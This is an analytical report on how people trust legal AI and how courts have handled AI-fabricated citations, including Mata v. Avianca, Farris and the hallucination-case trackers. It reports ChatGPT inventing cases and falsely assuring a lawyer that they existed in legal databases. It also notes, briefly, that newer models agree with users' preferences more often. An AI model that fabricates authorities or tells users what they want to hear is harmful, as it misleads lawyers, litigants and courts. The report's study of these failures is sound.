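Whether the judge was a human or an algorithm affected people's willingness to take the case to court more than it affected their trust. On a scale from 1 to 11, willingness averaged 8.39 for the human and 5.61 for the algorithm in the first experiment, and 8.30 and 5.36 in the second. In standard deviations, the gap in willingness was about twice the gap in trust (1.04 against 0.53 in the second experiment). If willingness rises steadily with trust, lower trust alone cannot explain why the gap in willingness was larger.

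Something other than the trust that was measured must therefore have made people reluctant. Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, so speed and cost don't explain it. Some may have felt that a person should end a marriage. Others may have feared mistakes, which the trust score may have missed because it included no question about accuracy. Accuracy may also seem less important in an uncontested divorce, because the couple already agree on the outcome.

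The researchers also gave participants different divorce cases. Some were simple, some had technical complications, such as a mortgage and unequal shares of property, and some had emotional complications, such as a spouse's mental health problems. In the first experiment, people trusted the algorithm less in the emotional case than in the simple one, while technical complications made no significant difference. The gap in trust between human and algorithm therefore seems to have been widest in the emotional case.

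In the second experiment, trust in the algorithm again fell in the emotional case, but trust in the human judge also fell, in both emotional and technical cases. The reported p-values suggest that emotional complications reduced trust in the human at least as much as trust in the algorithm, if the groups were of similar size. The gap in trust between the two was therefore probably no wider in emotional cases than in simple ones, and narrowest in technical cases. When Yalcin and colleagues combined three experiments with 3,039 people, the interaction between the type of case and the type of judge explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. The interaction had no detectable effect on willingness to go to court in either of the two experiments they describe in full.

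People may trust an algorithm less with feelings than with mortgages because they expect it to make more mistakes about feelings. They may also want a human to deal with feelings, however accurate the algorithm is. A trust score that combines fairness, bias, trustworthiness and predictability cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Judges who use AI for part of a decision

Courts are more likely to give a judge an AI tool than to replace the judge, and people's views depend on what the tool does. In a 2021 survey, 269 Lithuanians chose the level of automation they thought would lead to the fairest verdict at each of four stages of a decision: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an outcome, and carrying it out, which includes writing the ruling. For gathering information, 40% chose an intermediate level. Only 17% to 21% did so at each of the other stages, where a low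 level was the most popular choice. Legal professionals wanted less automation than other participants for carrying out the decision.

These answers fit the preference some British judges expressed for using AI where they could check its work. But a "fairest verdict" may mean a correct one, an unbiased one or one made by a human, so the survey does not show whether participants thought AI was less accurate at the later stages.

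In a separate online survey, 150 Americans rated their trust in AI for several court tasks. They trusted it less to set the length of a sentence than to set fines and fees, decide who could get bail, or help write a ruling. People who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, but that belief explained only 4.5% of the variation in trust. The analysis also treated each person's five ratings as if they came from five people, which makes the link look more certain than it is. People who trust AI may also assume that judges do.

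How people react to a judge who uses AI may depend on what they expect from a judge who doesn't. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025), 1,800 Black, Hispanic and white Americans read about bail and sentencing decisions. Participants generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI tools. However, Black participants rated AI-assisted decisions as fairer and more trustworthy than Hispanic and white participants did.

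Someone who expects a judge to be biased might welcome even a moderately accurate tool. Fine and colleagues cite survey data in which 84% of Black adults believed courts and police treated them less fairly than white people. However, they also describe low trust in the courts among Hispanic Americans, who did not respond to AI in the same way. In the German survey, neither experience of discrimination nor a low opinion of the legal system predicted whether people accepted legal AI. Distrust of courts may therefore be only part of the explanation.

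### Explaining a ruling to the losing side

An explanation might persuade the losing side that an AI-assisted ruling was accurate, or just that the court had treated them properly. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 ResponseSource press release, describes an experiment from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a case where the court had used AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

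The researchers measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, or emotional confidence in the process, averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Explanations therefore made a considerable difference, but mostly turned distrust into near neutrality.

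The larger rise was in confidence that the process was reliable, the experiment's closest measure of perceived accuracy. But the researchers attribute the increase in trust mainly to fairness. People who received an explanation felt more respected by the court, and this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

That percentage is less certain than the effect of the explanations, because the researchers controlled who received an explanation but not who felt respected. Someone who became convinced that the AI was accurate might have rated the court as more respectful as a result. To compare accuracy with respect, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how likely the ruling was to be correct, and the press release mentions no such question. It also describes no group that lost before a judge working without AI. The effect may therefore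 not be specific to AI, since people who lose in an ordinary court presumably also want to know why.

It is good for fewer litigants to intend to appeal only if the ruling was right. Courts find their mistakes through appeals, and litigants who lose because of an AI's error need to recognise it. A useful explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings more than appeals against wrong ones. An explanation that works mainly by showing respect could discourage both equally, so more errors would go uncorrected. The Dublin results do not show which of these effects explanations have.

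### Imagined cases and real litigants

Participants in these studies judged situations that they had read about, and none of the main studies is known to have asked how often they thought the system would be right. The closest questions varied:

| Study | Situation | Closest measure to perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Schneiders and colleagues | Short answers to legal questions | Confidence in acting on the advice |
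| Kieslich and colleagues | A dispute between tenant and landlord | How often people named AI errors as a risk |
| Yalcin and colleagues | An agreed divorce | Whether the judge seemed predictable |
| Fine and colleagues | A judge deciding on bail or a sentence | Trust in AI |
| ResponseSource | Losing a case in which the court used AI | Confidence that the process was reliable |

None of these is a good substitute. A judge who always sides with landlords is predictable but often wrong, and a person may feel confident about acting on advice because it is clear or welcome. Chen and colleagues did ask about accuracy in their robot court experiment, but only after telling participants that it was high.

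The Lithuanian survey came closest to including real litigants. More than half of its participants had been to court in some role, 24 of them as litigants, and those with court experience gave much the same answers as those without. But they answered questions about courts in general, not about an AI that had affected their own case.

People who represent themselves differ from these participants in ways that could strengthen or weaken the link between perceived accuracy and reliance. Yalcin and colleagues point out that they often bring the small, uncontested claims that courts are most likely to automate. Many cannot afford a lawyer, so they may rely on a chatbot they think is mediocre because they would otherwise have to guess. They also have more reason to check its answers than someone completing a survey, since they could lose their home over a mistake or be sanctioned for a false citation,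 though they may lack the legal knowledge to do so.

Litigants who ask a chatbot for advice also have to write the question themselves. In Schneiders and colleagues' experiments, every participant read the same prepared question and one finished answer. A tenant can leave out the lease clause that decides her case, then ask again until the chatbot agrees with her. If she loses, she may not find out whether the advice was wrong, her account was incomplete or the court made a mistake.

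## Fabricated citations and what they show about trust

Fabricated citations are among the few errors that force real users to explain why they relied on AI. A judge who finds one may order the lawyer to say who wrote the document, whether they used AI and how they checked its output. These answers concern real cases, unlike survey answers about a hypothetical divorce, but the lawyers giving them are trying to avoid punishment.

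### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and his lawyer Steven Schwartz needed precedents to stop the court from dismissing the case. Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account and only limited access to federal cases through another database, so he used ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes his testimony that he assumed it was "like a super search engine" and "could not possibly be fabricating cases".

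Schwartz's mistake was about what kind of tool ChatGPT was, more than about how often it was right. He took it for a search engine, which may return useless cases but can't return one that no court ever decided. He could have thought ChatGPT's answers were mediocre and still have ruled out the possibility that it invented cases, so asking him to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5 would not have revealed his misunderstanding.

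The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* checked at least one citation. Inner City Press reported that he told Judge Kevin Castel at the sanctions hearing that he had looked for a case called *Varghese*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. A case brief titled *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* quotes him as saying he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

For a single case, that is not absurd. Suppose a lawyer is 99% sure that a case from a chatbot is real, and her database lacks one real case in five. If she searches for the case and can't find it, she should still think it probably exists:

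(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.95

Castel told Schwartz that six of the cases were missing from Google. If the lawyer in the example could not find six cases, and they were either all real or all invented, the chance that they were real would fall below 1%. That assumes the gaps in the database are unrelated, which is doubtful because a database with few federal cases could easily lack all six. But a lawyer who thinks the AI cannot invent cases starts out 100% sure that they are real, and no number of failed searches can change her mind.

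Avianca's lawyers and the court reported that they could not find the cases. Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca responded by filing copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, ChatGPT had generated assurances that the cases existed and were in Westlaw and LexisNexis. According to Midpage's summary of the findings, also titled *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, LoDuca had signed and filed the papers without meaningfully verifying the cases.

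In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the fabricated cases after others had questioned them. Legal Dive reports that he also found Schwartz untruthful in calling ChatGPT a "supplement" to his research. Schwartz may have been sincere about what he believed, but his statement was also his best defence.

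### Two appeals in 2026

By 2026, lawyers could hardly claim never to have heard of fabricated cases. In the credit-reporting case *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, listed 16 fabricated quotations in lawyer Heather Hersh's reply brief and five other serious misstatements. Hersh explained instead that she had worked from copies of the cases publicly available online and had thought them accurate.

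The judges did not believe Hersh. They searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. Two of her other sources were generative AI products. One false quotation was attributed to the opposing side's brief, so a summary of a case could not explain it. When the court asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod rejected that too, concluded that Hersh had taken no steps to verify her factual assertions, and ordered her to pay $2,500. The case is therefore good evidence of reliance without checking, but almost no evidence of how accurate Hersh thought AI was.

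A court appointed Steven Howe to represent John Farris, who was appealing his sentence for a drug offence. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit says its judges became suspicious when they saw the file name of Howe's brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw. Howe admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then spent six hours supplementing.

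Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations were false and the brief misdescribed two cases. It cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing a longer sentence for a leadership role, when the court had upheld one. Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. The six hours of work on it apparently did not include opening the cases it cited. He did not say how accurate he had thought the draft was.

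The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### Errors in judges' own rulings

Wu names the two federal judges who had to correct AI errors in their rulings in 2025: Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey, in a securities class action, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, in a challenge to the state education board's teaching policies. The errors included citations to nonexistent cases, quotations the plaintiffs had never written and false descriptions of their claims.

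Judge Neals blamed an intern's use of AI, and Judge Wingate blamed a clerk's. Neither judge caught the errors before lawyers in the cases pointed them out. The Senate Judiciary Committee criticised both judges, and Neals banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Wu does not report how accurate the judges or their assistants thought the tools were.

The judges' opinions of AI may not have mattered much. A judge who signs a clerk's draft is relying on the clerk, and may not know that AI wrote some of it. LoDuca was in a similar position when he signed papers that Schwartz had researched. In such cases, even a careful person can sign a document containing a false citation because they trusted a colleague who had trusted AI. A survey that asked only the signers about AI would miss their colleagues' trust in it.

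### How many cases courts have recorded

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* requires that a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but he includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. He does not try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

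Other counts include different kinds of cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October by including suspected as well as confirmed ones. In February, the Fifth Circuit took a figure of 239 from Charlotin's database, but that figure covered only American lawyers and left out judges and self-represented people. Self-represented people account for most of the full database, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

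Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin's case count has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May. If Robert's quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, and decisions came evenly through the second quarter, courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now in the database by that day, so roughly 175 were missing. The third quarter was only 59 cases below the second, so late additions could remove much of that difference.

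### Why the count gives no rate of misplaced trust

To work out how often people trust AI too much, researchers would need to know how many filings people prepare with it. A lawyer who checks a draft and deletes two false citations never appears in the database, and neither does one whose false citation nobody notices. Two invented scenarios show how little the total reveals:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
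|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Drafts with a false citation | 20% | 2% |
| Of those, drafts that nobody checks | 20% | 50% |
| Of the errors filed, errors that a court records | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |

People skip the check two and a half times as often in Scenario B as in Scenario A, but the number of recorded cases is the same. A fall in recorded cases is just as ambiguous. If the share of drafts with a false citation in Scenario A fell to 10% while the share that nobody checked rose to 30%, recorded cases would fall by a quarter even though users had become more careless.

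The share of errors that courts record may also be changing. Elrod observed that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescribed real ones and 20% were false quotations. Because these figures include only errors that somebody caught, the subtler kinds probably make up a larger share of all the errors in court filings.

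The database is also a poor guide to which tools deserve trust. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, analysed the cases up to October 2025, excluding those in which people represented themselves. Most of the cases did not name the tool. Half of those that did involved ChatGPT, but that may only be because many lawyers use it.

### What vendors claim and what tests have found

Unlike court records, tests with known answers can measure a tool's error rate. The standard reference is still the 2024 Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, which found error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools. Legal AI companies say their tools are less likely than general chatbots to invent things because they draw answers from databases of real legal documents. The Stanford results support that claim, since the legal tools did better than general chatbots, but even the most accurate one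 was wrong in about one query out of six.

The chance of at least one error also grows with each question a lawyer asks while preparing a brief. Suppose the lawyer asks 15 questions and errors are independent. With an error rate of 17% per question, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.83¹⁵, or about 94%. With an error rate of 1%, it is still about 14%. A lawyer who correctly believes that a tool is 99% accurate could therefore still be wrong to file a brief without checking it.

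The Stanford figures are too old to describe the tools of late 2026. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters say their products have improved since then, but Wu gives no new error rate from either. Both companies also stress that answers link to the cases they cite, so that users can check them. Users can quickly spot a nonexistent case this way, but the links would have helped Howe catch his errors only if he had followed them and read the decisions. His brief shows that CoCounsel, a legal database's own AI tool, could still make such mistakes in the months after August 2025, when his office acquired it, but it doesn't show how often.

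Newer evidence on invented references comes from outside law. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that retested 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, for 50 faults and habits reported in earlier research. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that did not exist. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed, and this finding covers academic sources rather than court decisions, but it fits Charlotin's explanation for the falling count.

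The same analysis found that newer models approve of users' preferences more often. If this carries over to legal questions, a litigant who asks for cases on her side may get real ones that don't quite support her. A lawyer who learned about AI from *Mata* might check only that each case exists. That lawyer would overestimate the risk of invented cases and underestimate the risk of real ones that don't quite support the argument.

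### Why false citations convince people

A case citation gives the case's name, volume, page, court and year. A person who invented one would have to intend to deceive, and few lawyers would risk that, so readers have had good reason to take the format as a sign that the case exists. A language model produces the same format whether or not the case exists. The invented *Varghese* decision even listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel. If real and invented citations look the same, their appearance should not make a reader more confident that a case is real.

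It is plausible that fluent prose and realistic citations make readers more confident in false statements, but this is mostly conjecture. Schneiders and colleagues found that laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. But the answers differed in content as well as style, so the experiment can't show that fluency was the cause. To test this, researchers would need to give lawyers the same false statement with and without a realistic citation, in polished and in clumsy prose, and ask how likely it was to be true.

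Automation bias is the other likely reason false citations get through, and there is more research on it. Its application to legal citations is still conjecture, but a simple calculation shows why lawyers might check less as a tool improves. If checking a citation takes five minutes and one in ten is false, a lawyer spends 50 minutes for each false one she finds. If one in a hundred is false, she spends more than eight hours. At $300 an hour, that time costs $2,500, the same amount Hersh had to pay. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would have little reason to check, although the harm to her client and her reputation should matter more.

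Less checking can cancel out an improvement in the tool. If a tool produces 1,000 citations and 100 are false, a lawyer who checks 95% of the citations will miss about five false ones. If a better tool reduces the false ones to ten but she checks 40% of the citations, she will miss about six.

The court cases don't confirm this account, since neither Howe nor Schwartz seems to have grown careless after a long run of correct answers. Howe said he had never before used CoCounsel in this way for an appeal, and Schwartz described ChatGPT as a new site he had heard of. Schwartz started out with a false idea of what the tool was, and Howe apparently didn't check. Lawyers who have used a tool successfully for years may be more at risk, but their errors may also be subtle enough to escape notice.

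### Who has to check, and does belief matter?

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October. It allows AI to support judges but not to replace their decisions. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's central rule, that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools and remain fully accountable for the result.

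Judges have to verify an AI tool's output, such as a summary, however reliable they think the tool is. Measured reliability matters at an earlier stage, because the judiciary ran pilots to test how reliable AI tools were and how much human checking they required. The amount of checking could therefore vary between tasks, based on those tests rather than an individual judge's impression.

Colin Birss, the judge who leads on AI and issued the statement, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). He said he already knew the answer and could recognise whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable. Schwartz used ChatGPT to find out something he didn't know, so he needed to check its answers against another source.

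In the United States, the Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", and that lawyers need to understand how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted legal technology company. A lawyer therefore has the same duty whether they think CoCounsel is excellent or poor. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata*, Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a "reliable" AI tool, but that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

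A lawyer's beliefs can still affect the punishment. Castel's finding of bad faith concerned what the lawyers knew or avoided knowing, and the Sixth Circuit gave Howe credit for his candour. But simple ignorance is a weaker excuse than it once was. Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks, if they ever could.

Courts disagree more about whether AI needs its own rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers and self-represented litigants certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. It dropped the idea after commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida has changed its rules so that filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that citations are accurate matters at least as much as checking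 that the cases exist, since every case the judges questioned in Howe's brief was real.

In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, also decided against a general duty to declare the use of AI. Its final report of 29 October 2026 recommends a practice direction to clarify the existing duties of accuracy and verification, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. People who represent themselves were outside its remit, but Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that the council's working group called for clear guidance for them as a matter of urgency. Unlike a lawyer, a tenant without a legal database may not know how to check for false citations.
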